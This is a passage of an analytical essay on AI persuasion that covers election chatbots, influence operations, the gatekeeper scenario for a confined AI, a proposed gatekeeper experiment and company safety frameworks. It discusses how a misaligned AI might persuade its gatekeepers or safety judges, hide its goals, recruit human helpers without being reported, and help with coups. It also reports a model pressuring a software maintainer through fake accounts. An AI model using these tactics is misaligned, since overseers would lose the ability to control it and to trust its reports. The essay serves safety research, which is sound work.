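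A partner at the texting firm Vector Political gives a much higher rate, saying that 5% to 10% of people respond (quoted in Javaid, 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). The same partner reports 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per hundred texts. These claims can both be true if each voter received between four and twelve texts.

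These response rates are so low that the elections reveal almost nothing about how persuasive the chatbots were. Suppose that 1.7% of targeted voters reply and that the conversation moves each of them by 13 percentage points, roughly AI's average effect in the laboratory. The average shift among all the targeted voters is then

$$0.017 \times 13 \approx 0.2 \text{ pp}.$$

If only the 15% or so of repliers who stay for a long conversation get the full effect, the average falls to about 0.03. Nobody could detect an effect of either size in an election where the polls were off by four points. The results would have looked the same even if the chatbots had been as persuasive with voters as with study participants.

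Some evidence suggests that AI can also change opinions about real elections once people are listening. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Tadepalli and Simon, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which people talked to an AI that supported a leading candidate in the United States, Canada or Poland. The conversations changed people's preferences more than typical political ads do. Voters usually care more about who governs them than about a single policy, so this is a harder test than most. But the researchers had again recruited people who were willing to talk.

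### Getting people to listen

Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting people's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaigning, including the cost of reaching people. So although a language model produces arguments for almost nothing, it cuts the total cost by only a quarter to a half. Most of the remaining cost is presumably for getting people to listen.

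People could also go to a chatbot themselves, but few do so for political advice. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of US adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. It also describes research by Jonathan Nagler, who found that people asking chatbots about politics wanted facts, such as the date of an election, much more often than advice on whom to vote for.

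Governments that run covert propaganda have the same problem. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), which Tadepalli cites, describes five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. The company rated them on the Breakout Scale, which measures from 1 to 6 how far an operation has spread among real audiences. None scored above 2, which means activity on several platforms without reaching authentic communities. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts to make it look as if people were interested. In an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public (2024), OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo said that AI doesn't solve the main problem of distribution.

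That report is two and a half years old, and later ones are mixed. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, covers accounts that probably originated in China and blamed data centres for higher electricity prices. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* reports that OpenAI gave this activity its lowest rating. But two months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* rated an operation at the low end of Category Three, because there were some signs that it had reached real audiences. Most of its posts got few views, but its Telegram channels typically had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. AI may have had little to do with those follower counts, since ChatGPT's known contribution to most of the channels was a logo and some summaries.

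OpenAI can also only report the operations it catches. Tadepalli asks whether readers have ever seen an anonymous AI account change anyone's mind on social media, but they wouldn't recognise a successful one as AI. Still, if AI propaganda were changing many people's opinions, some of the effect should be visible even if its source wasn't.

These operations mostly posted short comments that hardly anybody read. A gatekeeper would read everything the AI wrote, and none of the operations tested whether AI can win over such a reader.

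### How good is AI at persuasion outside the laboratory?

Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, gives examples of persuasive ability between the median person and the superhuman. They start with the median professional, such as a salesperson making a sale or a diplomat in a negotiation. Above that are the best humans, such as Henry Kissinger and Zhou Enlai in diplomacy and Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion. Superhuman persuasion, for Linch, would be better than theirs in several important ways.

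Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, estimates that AI is more persuasive than professionals but less persuasive than the best humans in laboratory settings, while in the real world it is still between the median person and professionals.

Linch's main reason for the lower estimate is that AI persuasion has had so little visible effect. This is fair evidence about influence, which is partly what Linch wants to measure, but much weaker evidence about skill in a conversation, because even a skilled persuader has no effect without an audience. Linch's better argument is that industries that depend on persuasion have adopted language models at about the normal rate for office work, and more slowly than software engineering has. Sales teams already have customers who will listen, so they should be eager to use a superior persuader. Custom, legal risk and a preference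 for human voices might explain some of the delay, but probably not all of it.

The laboratory estimate is the more relevant of the two for confinement, because the AI only has to persuade one person, who is present and reading its messages. But that estimate comes from people who, unlike a gatekeeper, had no duty to resist.

### People who were persuaded without signing up for a study

A few cases outside the laboratory point the other way. In the most controversial, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters publicly credit the comments that change their minds, so the researchers could count successes. The Zurich accounts, which used GPT-4o, ranked at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users, according to Linch. In an earlier OpenAI test, paid raters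 had compared the same model's arguments with replies from the forum and placed the model at about the 78th percentile.

The gap between 78 and 98 is hard to interpret because a rater judging an argument isn't the same as a poster being persuaded by it. The comparison group was also ordinary forum users, not professionals. And a person who posts on a forum with that name has asked to be persuaded, which is nearly the opposite of a gatekeeper's position.

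The methods were indefensible. The forum's users hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment, and they couldn't withdraw because they didn't know about it. In different comments, the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

Linch argues that the study's lack of ethics makes it a more realistic test, because an AI trying to take power wouldn't follow research guidelines. That's a good point about the AI's willingness to lie, but the lies that worked on Reddit wouldn't work on a gatekeeper. A confined AI can't pretend to be a trauma counsellor, since the gatekeeper knows it's an AI. It would have to lie about its intentions, its abilities or what would happen after its release, and a gatekeeper may find those claims harder to check than a life story.

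The case of Google's chatbot LaMDA is closer to confinement. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had been testing the system for offensive output, became convinced it was sentient. LaMDA had written that it was afraid of being switched off. Lemoine took his claim to managers, found LaMDA a lawyer, and published some of his conversations with it. Google said the evidence didn't support his claim, put him on leave for breaking confidentiality rules, and later dismissed him.

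Lemoine wasn't a gatekeeper, and nobody had warned him that LaMDA might try to win him over. There is also no good evidence that it was trying to. But his job was to examine the system, and he lost that job for taking its side against his employer. LaMDA was also far less capable than the models of 2026. Lemoine was only one of many people at Google who used LaMDA, so his case can't show how often this happens, but it does refute the idea that only naive members of the public respond to an AI in this way.

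Many ordinary users have become attached to particular models too. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, some users protested as if they had lost a friend, and the company brought the old model back for paying subscribers within days. The UK AI Security Institute studied how such attachment develops in a four-week randomised experiment. Some participants talked to a model adjusted to seek a relationship with them. They enjoyed the conversations less as the weeks passed, but they showed more signs of attachment and became keener to seek out AI company in future.

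An experiment with a single conversation can't detect attachment that grows over repeated conversations. If attachment can grow even while enjoyment falls, a gatekeeper who finds the AI increasingly dull may not notice that they are becoming attached to it.

### Gatekeeper and participant, point by point

| | Study participant | Gatekeeper | Who is easier to persuade? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | Paid to take part in the chat | Paid to read what the AI writes | About equal |
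| Prior commitment | Often a mild opinion | A duty to refuse without good evidence | Participant |
| Warning | Not told that the other side is an AI | Knows it is an AI and may want to get out | Probably the participant |
| Stakes | Nothing, or up to £1 | A job, and possibly a disaster | Probably the participant |
| Time | About 15 minutes | Can stop and decide later | Participant |
| Repeated contact | Usually one conversation | Perhaps months of them | Gatekeeper |
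| Consultation | Alone | Can ask colleagues, if the rules allow it | Participant |
| Result | A rating, a small gift or a signature | A deliberate act with serious consequences | Participant |

Most of the rows favour the gatekeeper, but they don't matter equally. Attention matters a great deal, because a lack of it is the main reason for AI's poor record of persuasion in public life. About 17 of every thousand voters who got a text from a campaign's chatbot replied. A gatekeeper's job requires replying, so the AI's poor results in the midterms and the propaganda operations are almost no evidence that confinement would hold.

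A gatekeeper's best protection is a commitment to refuse. Simon's second difficulty, that people who already have a view are hard to move, applies more strongly to a gatekeeper than to most voters. But a useful gatekeeper has promised to refuse unless there is good evidence of safety, so an AI that makes the evidence look good doesn't have to persuade the gatekeeper to break that promise.

Warning a gatekeeper that they are talking to an AI may help less than expected. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and tried to persuade each participant of the opposite view, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking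 to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many saw no point in arguing with something whose position they believed was fixed.

If gatekeepers react the same way, telling them only that they are talking to an AI could make them easier to persuade. They would also need to know that it may be trying to get out, which Tomaino's participants had no reason to suspect, and they would need to keep arguing. But the AI can learn from each counterargument what the gatekeeper finds convincing. Gatekeepers could avoid this by writing their objections down and discussing them with a colleague instead of typing them to the AI.

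High stakes should make a gatekeeper more careful, and a person who would lose their job over a mistake has a good reason to check the AI's claims. But the AI can also use the stakes to argue that more people will die each day its release is delayed, an appeal that wouldn't mean much in a discussion of a minor policy. People with something to lose can still be fooled. Participants in a quiz run by Liu and colleagues earned money for correct answers and still often accepted the AI's wrong advice, although the sums were small and checking facts wasn't their job.

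A delay before the decision helps, but probably not because the effect of the conversation wears off overnight. In the 2025 *Science* experiments, about 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o was left after a month. If it faded at a steady rate, the share left after one day would be

$$0.4^{1/30} \approx 0.97.$$

The AI's persuasive effect might fade faster at first, but a gatekeeper who just goes home and sleeps could easily be almost as persuaded the next morning. Waiting helps when the gatekeeper uses the time to do something useful, such as checking the AI's claims or explaining the case for release to a sceptical colleague.

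Repeated contact is the gatekeeper's clearest disadvantage. It gives the AI more attempts and more information about the gatekeeper, and gives the gatekeeper time to grow attached to the AI. Rotating gatekeepers would limit attachment but let the AI meet more people who might give in, so it makes sense mainly when attachment is the bigger danger.

### From a shift in opinion to an open door

Laboratory results are hard to apply to a gatekeeper because changing an opinion is different from deliberately releasing an AI. Experiments typically report the average shift in opinion, but a gatekeeper's decision depends on whether a conversation ever produces a very large shift.

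Suppose that a gatekeeper's willingness to release the AI, on a scale from 0 to 100, starts at 5 and must reach 90 before the gatekeeper acts. The conversation must then raise it by 85 points. Suppose also that the effects of conversations follow a bell curve. The averages below are close to the effects measured in the laboratory for AI and for elite debaters, but the spreads are made up.

| Average shift | Spread (standard deviation) | Chance of release |
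| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 points | 25 points | 0.2% |
| 8 points | 25 points | 0.1% |
| 13 points | 30 points | 0.8% |
| 8 points | 30 points | 0.5% |

If the spread of reactions stays the same, AI's lead over a debater makes release at most about twice as likely, but a modest increase in the spread makes it four or five times as likely. The risk therefore depends most on how much people's reactions differ, especially at the extreme, which an average effect doesn't show. A model that completely won over one person in a hundred would be dangerous even if it left most people unmoved, whereas moving nearly everyone by 13 points wouldn't be enough to make this gatekeeper release it.

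Even a 0.2% chance per conversation gives about an 18% chance of at least one release over a hundred independent conversations. But real gatekeepers might not follow a bell curve. Some might refuse no matter what the AI said, and for them the chance would be zero.

### Most AI systems have no gatekeeper

Most current AI systems aren't confined in the old sense, because their makers connect them to the internet and give them tools. The campaign chatbots had permission to text strangers from the start. In 2026 some AI agents left test environments meant to contain them, but no publicly reported case involved an AI persuading a gatekeeper to let it out.

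Many people share what remains of the gatekeeper's job. Employees at AI companies decide whether a model is ready for release. Users of coding agents decide whether to let the agent run a command or open a file, which is a very small version of the gatekeeper's decision. These users are in a much weaker position than the gatekeeper in the table, and a tired one would need hardly any persuasion to click "allow". They want the task finished, may see dozens of requests in an afternoon, and usually have little reason to suspect that the agent has goals of its own.

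A developer could still confine a new model before deciding how to use it, and would have good reason to if it distrusted the model. The question would then again be whether the model could persuade the people talking to it to let it out.

### An experiment that could answer the question

Nobody seems to have published a study in which an AI tries to persuade a trained gatekeeper with real stakes to release it. Hackenburg and colleagues tested skilled persuaders, but only on ordinary participants. The box games had committed gatekeepers, but a person played the AI and the gatekeeper usually had little to lose.

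Researchers could run a better experiment by recruiting people with relevant experience, such as security staff, auditors and employees who review AI models, and training them for a day or two. Each recruit would get a file of evidence about a confined AI, talk to it for two hours and then decide whether to release it into a sealed simulation. Half of the AIs would be safe under written rules, and the other half would have a hidden instruction to do something forbidden after release.

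The gatekeeper would earn $1,000 for a correct decision, $500 for refusing a safe AI and nothing for releasing an unsafe one. A gatekeeper who always refused would average $750 and never release an unsafe AI, so the payments would reward caution while still giving the gatekeeper a reason to listen.

The researchers would randomly assign the gatekeepers of unsafe AIs to three groups. In the first, the AI would try to get out and could say anything within agreed limits. In the second, the same model would answer questions without arguing for its release. In the third, a skilled human negotiator or con artist would play the AI. The difference in wrongful releases between the first two groups would measure the effect of the AI's persuasion, and comparing the first group with the third would show whether that persuasion was superhuman in this setting.

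If wrongful releases rose from 2% without persuasion to 6% with it, the researchers would need about 375 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If none of the 375 gatekeepers facing a persuasive AI released it, the true rate would probably be below 0.8%. Later versions could add daily contact for four weeks, a mandatory one-day wait or a second gatekeeper to measure how much each changes the result.

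These experiments would need the participants' informed consent, which the Zurich researchers did not get. They would also need a ban on real threats and on using the gatekeepers' private lives, and an independent observer who could stop a conversation. Some of these limits would make the AI less persuasive than a ruthless one might be. However, losing $1,000 is much less frightening than causing a disaster, so the gatekeepers might be less careful than real ones. These errors push in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

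Three groups of 375 gatekeepers, plus an equal number of gatekeepers with safe AIs, would make about 2,250 conversations. That is far fewer than in the comparison with debaters and canvassers, but each conversation would need a different gatekeeper, and recruiting that many people with relevant experience would be hard.

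## Why superhuman persuasion would be dangerous

An AI more persuasive than any human could do a lot of harm without convincing a gatekeeper to release it. Most AI systems already talk to the public, and a confined one still talks to its developers. The harm could come through these conversations, in some cases without the AI having any harmful goal.

### Altman's forecast

In October 2023 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, posted that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. He added that this "may lead to some very strange outcomes" (quoted in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*). Fox News noted at the time that he didn't say what the outcomes might be.

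The order in which AI systems gain abilities matters because companies take precautions against systems that look dangerous. A model that was mediocre at science and hacking but brilliant at persuasion might not look dangerous, so its makers might release it to everyone.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* predicts nearly the opposite order, with superhuman mathematics arriving long before superhuman persuasion. Its author reasons, much as Armstrong does, that evolution has made people better at social skills than at mathematics. But the author is unsure about this because language models already seem fairly persuasive.

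So far each prediction looks right by its own standard. AI beat elite debaters in short text conversations, but it also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and nobody has shown that it can outdo the best human diplomats or politicians. Altman's forecast was about general intelligence rather than mathematics, and people still disagree about whether AI has reached general intelligence. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) says that 2025 proved him right, and warns about the danger of "understanding" as a business model. But a chatbot can harm people who feel understood by it even if it is no more persuasive than a human, so that danger doesn't settle whether the forecast was correct.

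### Getting people to act for it

A confined AI could ask people to do things it can't do itself, such as transfer money or handle chemicals. It would have to find someone with the right access, give them a reason to help and keep them cooperating until the job was done. That person wouldn't have to know what the job was, and a laboratory technician, for example, might think they were filling a routine order.

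To do harm through persuasion, an AI may have to keep up a false story for weeks, which takes more than skill at winning arguments. It also needs a goal that people wouldn't knowingly help with, either its own or one that a user gave it.

Some evidence suggests that current models will try to influence people who stand in their way. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, call the incident social engineering, which means getting past security by manipulating people. The institute says no harm resulted. The model wasn't confined, because it had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off.

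The plan can fail because people talk. Suppose each person the AI approaches helps with probability $a$ and reports it with probability $b$, and that one report is enough to stop it. The chance of recruiting $n$ helpers before anyone reports it is

$$\left(\frac{a}{a+b}\right)^n.$$

If one person in a thousand helps and one in a hundred reports it, the AI has a 9% chance of getting one helper before someone reports it, and less than a 0.1% chance of getting three. Approaching more people doesn't improve these odds. A more persuasive AI that reversed the two rates would have a 91% chance of getting one helper and a 75% chance of getting three. A plan that needs several people therefore depends heavily on how persuasive the AI is, while one that needs a single helper might succeed by luck.

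An AI that recruited a few helpers would also still be far from ruling a country. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, thinks that seizing power by force is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest, and would rather they focus on large threats short of a takeover. That seems a fair objection to the more dramatic stories, but one misled person in a laboratory that handles dangerous materials could still cause a disaster.

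### Convincing the people who judge its safety

Before a company releases a model or gives it more access, someone has to decide that doing so is safe enough. A misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with what its developers want, has a reason to influence that decision. If it succeeds, its developers will let it out themselves, so it won't have to escape.

A confined AI may not have to argue for its release. According to *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, it will usually be in people's interest to trust what a capable AI tells them, and the danger is that they won't notice when something is off, or won't pursue it if they do. The paper considers it a mistake to imagine a salesman trying to convince them of something. An AI that helps write safety tests and summarise their results would have many chances to make a bad result look unimportant.

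To do this, the AI has to know roughly what its judges are looking for and hide its goals from them until the assessment ends. Persuasive skill matters less if the judges already rely on the AI.

In principle, a careful judge can ignore a model's persuasive case for its own safety. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is unsafe, and the model gives an excellent explanation of why it is safe. If an unsafe model would be just as likely to give an equally good explanation, the explanation is not evidence and the judge should stay at 10%. In practice, it's hard to find an argument convincing and give it no weight. It is easier not to ask the model and to rely on tests whose results it can't influence.

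Leaders already deal with persuasive advisers who have their own agendas, usually by listening to several who disagree. The same approach should help with persuasive AIs, as long as the people listening can follow the disagreement. It would help much less if the subject became too difficult for any human to understand, or if all the AI advisers were copies of the same model.

### One persuader, millions of listeners

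A human persuader who is wrong misleads a limited number of people, and another persuader may be wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose that before a referendum, 10,000 canvassers each talk to 1,000 voters and win over 1% of them to whichever side the canvasser happens to support. Each canvasser moves 10 votes. If their opinions are random, most of this cancels out, and the typical net effect is

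$$10\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=1{,}000 \text{ votes}.$$

An AI that talks to the same 10 million voters and wins over 1% of them, always for one side, moves 100,000 votes. Its effect is a hundred times as large, even though it is no more persuasive than a canvasser in any single conversation.

An AI could give millions of people the same message, as a television channel does, but it could also answer each person's objections. Parties coordinate canvassers too, but people may treat an AI as a neutral source when they wouldn't trust a party.

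The campaign chatbots of 2026 had little effect because hardly anyone replied to them. An assistant that people already consult every day doesn't have that problem. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that systems may persuade people even if nobody designed them to, and that future systems could become more persuasive by forming ongoing relationships with their users.

An AI could persuade people without trying to change their minds. Linch counts it as persuasion when training has made a model sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear) or has given it values that lead it to present facts selectively. Even a slight bias would be dangerous if the model had enough users.

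The uniformity that makes this dangerous also makes it easier to detect. A researcher can ask a model the same question 10,000 times, a check nobody could run on 10,000 canvassers, and the company can then correct every copy at once. This works less well if the model treats each user differently, or if the company likes the result. Competition between models also helps, but companies train them on much of the same text, so they may all share the same biases.

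### Power for whoever owns the best persuader

Even an AI that does exactly what its owner wants can be dangerous to everybody else. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar, 2025) compares the familiar scenario, in which a superhuman AI seizes power for itself, with one in which a small group controls the AI and it seizes power for them. The second scenario doesn't require misalignment, and an AI that is better at following instructions makes it easier.

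Persuasion could be especially useful in a coup, because whether people join depends on what they expect others to do. Ten generals might each be willing to support a coup only if at least six of the others did, so none would move first. If an AI privately convinced each of them that six others had already agreed, they would all join, which would make the claim true. Linch mentions a similar case, in which somebody spreads the belief that all the other generals support a coup. The deception fails if the generals ask each other, so the AI would also have to make them afraid to ask.

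The owner could gain power legally too. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that benefits them and show them the evidence. A superhuman AI could be very good at finding actions that benefit both them and its owner. Binder compares this to market making, in which a trader is always ready to buy or sell shares and profits from the difference in price, while everyone who trades is also better off. A company whose AI found and arranged most of the good deals in an economy would take a share of each one, and could become extremely powerful without deceiving anybody.

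Rivals and governments are the main obstacle. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, nonplus (2026) estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes involving only the leader of an AI company account for about 8 of those 23 percentage points. That share is low mainly because the company's own government would probably notice its growing power and could step in. These are partly gut estimates, and they cover every way that AI could concentrate power, not just persuasion. But a government can only stop a company that it recognises as a threat, and a superb persuader would be well suited to convincing officials that the company isn't one.

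### Beliefs that drift from the truth

In the experiments, people rarely noticed when an AI's claims were false, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones. A simple model shows what this could do to public opinion. Take a question with one right answer, and let $x$ be the share of people who believe it. Each month, persuaders win over a share $a$ of those who are wrong and a share $b$ of those who are right. Opinion stops changing when $a(1-x)=bx$, which gives

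$$x=\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If true and false arguments are equally persuasive, the share of people who eventually believe the truth, $x$, equals the share of persuasion that happens to support it. For example, if 90% of people start out right but two thirds of the persuasion supports the wrong answer, belief in the truth eventually falls to 33%. It falls to 50% if true arguments are twice as persuasive as false ones, and to 67% if they are four times as persuasive.

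The model leaves out several things that protect people. People who are wrong about the price of bread find out when they buy some. The effect of a single conversation also mostly fades, so the persuasion has to continue to have a lasting effect. The drift is more likely on questions that people can't quickly settle from experience, such as what causes a rare disease or what we owe to future generations. On moral questions, even an honest and well-meaning AI could persuade everybody of the same mistake, because there is no agreed way to check the answers.

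The same ability can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had more than 2,000 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. Many psychologists had thought that conspiracy theorists hardly respond to evidence. This result suggests that many of them had never met anyone who knew enough about their theory to answer them.

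In a later study, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o was about as good at talking uncertain people into a conspiracy theory as out of one. But telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories. In the simple model above, a rule like that gives the truth an advantage it wouldn't otherwise have. Whether public belief drifts may therefore depend on the rules companies give their AI models and on whether anyone can remove those rules.

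### Which routes need an escape?

None of these routes requires the AI to escape first, and none requires it to be smarter than people overall.

| Route | Does the AI need a harmful goal? | What access does it need? | What must it do well, besides persuade? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Getting people to act for it | Yes, its own or a user's | A text channel to someone useful | Plan the task |
| Convincing its judges | Yes, its own | Contact with its developers | Hide its goals |
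| Same lean, millions of listeners | No | Ordinary public release | Nothing |
| Power for its owner | No, the owner has one | Whatever the owner gives it | Depends on the owner's plan |
| Drift from the truth | No | Ordinary public release | Nothing |

Confinement reduces the dangers that depend on reaching the public, because a confined AI can talk to few people. It does little to stop an AI from influencing the people who evaluate it. A model that seems harmless and passes every safety test could be released to millions of users without ever having to persuade a gatekeeper to let it out.

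### Linch's case for concern

Linch thinks persuasion is among the most important risks from AI, while many people in AI safety treat it as one risk among many. Linch argues that AI persuasion is within the human range today, but that it could greatly exceed the best humans and is reasonably likely to do so soon. On this view, persuasion is a key ability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to an AI takeover, and it could be catastrophic even without one. Linch also argues that people should do much more to reduce the danger.

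One of Linch's central examples of superhuman persuasion is an AI that is substantially better than Sam Altman at corporate politics. Linch doesn't imagine anything like hypnosis, or a sentence that hijacks the reader's mind, which is what people often imagine when they hear about the box games. Skill at corporate politics is a more believable danger, but it's also harder to test, because nobody can run a controlled experiment on corporate politics with a few hundred volunteers.

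The fourth part is the easiest to defend. Linch worries that persuasive AI could give people false beliefs just when they need to make good decisions about superhuman AI, or lock in preferences they would have given up after more reflection. Both could happen through ordinary chatbots. The claim about takeover is more doubtful, because an AI good enough at hacking may not need to persuade many people. The agents that got out of OpenAI's test environments in 2026 apparently did so without persuading anyone to release them.

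Most of the essay predates a METR report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI can do all AI research by itself, and leans towards making a pause in AI development a higher priority.

If fully automated research comes first, superhuman persuasion may be the main danger only briefly, or never. The automated researchers could improve persuasion along with everything else, and by then an AI might have more direct ways to achieve its goals. But people would still have to decide whether to hand research over to AI, and they would probably rely on AI systems for much of the evidence. An AI they trusted could influence that decision without being a superhuman persuader.

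### How far can words move people?

Some people doubt that superhuman persuasion is possible. If extraordinary political talent existed, we would expect a few people to have risen to power repeatedly in very different circumstances, but there are hardly any clear cases. Most famous leaders rose once or twice, and may have been the right person at the right time. If talent makes so little difference among humans, an AI with more of it might not gain much. However, a politician has only one career and can't talk to every voter, so the lack of clear cases may reflect a lack of time as much as a limit on persuasion.

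The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than they think other people are. If our ancestors had been easy to mislead, listening to others would have harmed them and they would have stopped doing it. So people evolved to compare what they hear with what they already believe, and to consider whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. Mercier finds that propaganda, election campaigns and advertising mostly fail unless they agree with what the audience already thinks.

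This fits the weak effects that AI persuasion has had so far outside the laboratory. But Mercier also thinks that people are open to good arguments, which is why they can learn from each other, and giving reasons and evidence is what AI does best. The usual checks may also work badly on an AI. People can often guess a salesman's aims but not a model's, if it has any. And a model that has been right about many small things will seem competent and well-meaning when it misleads someone about something important.

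The experiments suggest a limit on how much an AI can gain by making more factual claims. In the comparison with debaters, each doubling of the number of claims added about 1.7 percentage points to the shift in opinion. At that rate, shifting opinions by another 10 points would take nearly six more doublings, from 37 claims per conversation to more than 2,000, and nobody could read that many in a quarter of an hour. To be much more persuasive, an AI would have to choose its claims better, talk to people for longer or use some other method.

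Binder answers the sceptics with an argument about mutual benefit. Even if tricks and emotional appeals have limited effect, an AI can always persuade people by finding something that is good for them, and a more intelligent AI will find more such things. Binder treats this honest persuasion as a lower bound on what an AI can do, and expects even the lower bound to be well above the human level. That seems right about deals, but it doesn't mean that an AI could persuade anyone of anything, because honest persuasion won't get a confined AI released if releasing it would be bad for the gatekeeper.

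Competition could also limit the damage. If every side has an equally good persuader and they all reach the same people, their efforts should roughly cancel, as they do for opposing lawyers. But one side may own a much better model, and on some questions all sides may want the public to believe the same thing. Every AI company has an interest in convincing the public that AI is safe, for example. People who get tired of being persuaded may stop listening to arguments and trust only those who seem to be on their side. That would protect them from manipulation, but they would also miss good arguments.

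### What OpenAI and Google do about it

OpenAI and Google have each published a framework that describes which model abilities could cause severe harm and what the company will do when a model acquires them. The two companies have moved in opposite directions on persuasion.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of four kinds of risk, along with cybersecurity, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, and a model's ability to act autonomously. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that a tracked risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable, but it doesn't say which of these criteria persuasion fails. OpenAI planned to address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning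 and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert propaganda.

Researchers can measure persuasion, at least in the laboratory, so OpenAI was probably thinking of the last two criteria. Propaganda is old, and its effects are usually slow and at least partly reversible. That reasoning works fairly well for gradual changes in public beliefs, but badly for an AI that convinces its judges it is safe, because one wrong approval could have immediate and irreversible consequences.

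Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The blogger Zvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI hadn't even put persuasion on its new list of risks that need more research, such as models deliberately underperforming in tests.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would change the framework again. It gave two reasons, neither about persuasion: its Astra model might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks, and an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still judging Astra by the existing framework on 1 September, and links to the April 2025 announcement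 that had dropped persuasion.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the change applied the laboratory's research on how AI manipulates people. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets a warning level for models that could "systematically and substantially" change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, enough to cause severe harm. Google calls the level exploratory because research on the subject is at an early stage.

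Google recommends the same protection against theft for such a model as for one that could help with biological or cyber attacks. It argues that stronger protection isn't warranted because manipulation does harm more slowly and society can defend itself. OpenAI may have stopped tracking persuasion partly because it is slow, but Google tracks it and takes its slowness into account when deciding how much protection is enough.

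Google DeepMind tests a model on people to find out whether it is near the warning level. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. The researchers told AI models to manipulate people's choices in areas such as simulated investments and dietary supplements. The models were least effective on health, and success in one area didn't predict success in another. A single persuasion score would therefore be misleading, because a model that failed to influence people's choice of supplements might still be good at influencing a safety reviewer. The models used manipulative tactics most often when explicitly told to.

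These studies fit Google's view of manipulation as misuse, in which a person uses the model to manipulate others. For misuse risks, the framework requires safeguards before a model is released externally, but not for use by the company's own staff. A misaligned AI would have the most reason to influence those staff. A separate part of the framework covers misalignment, including risky internal uses, and assesses whether a model can get around basic oversight. Persuading an overseer would presumably count, but the definition doesn't mention persuasion, and the published studies tested investors and vitamin buyers rather than overseers.
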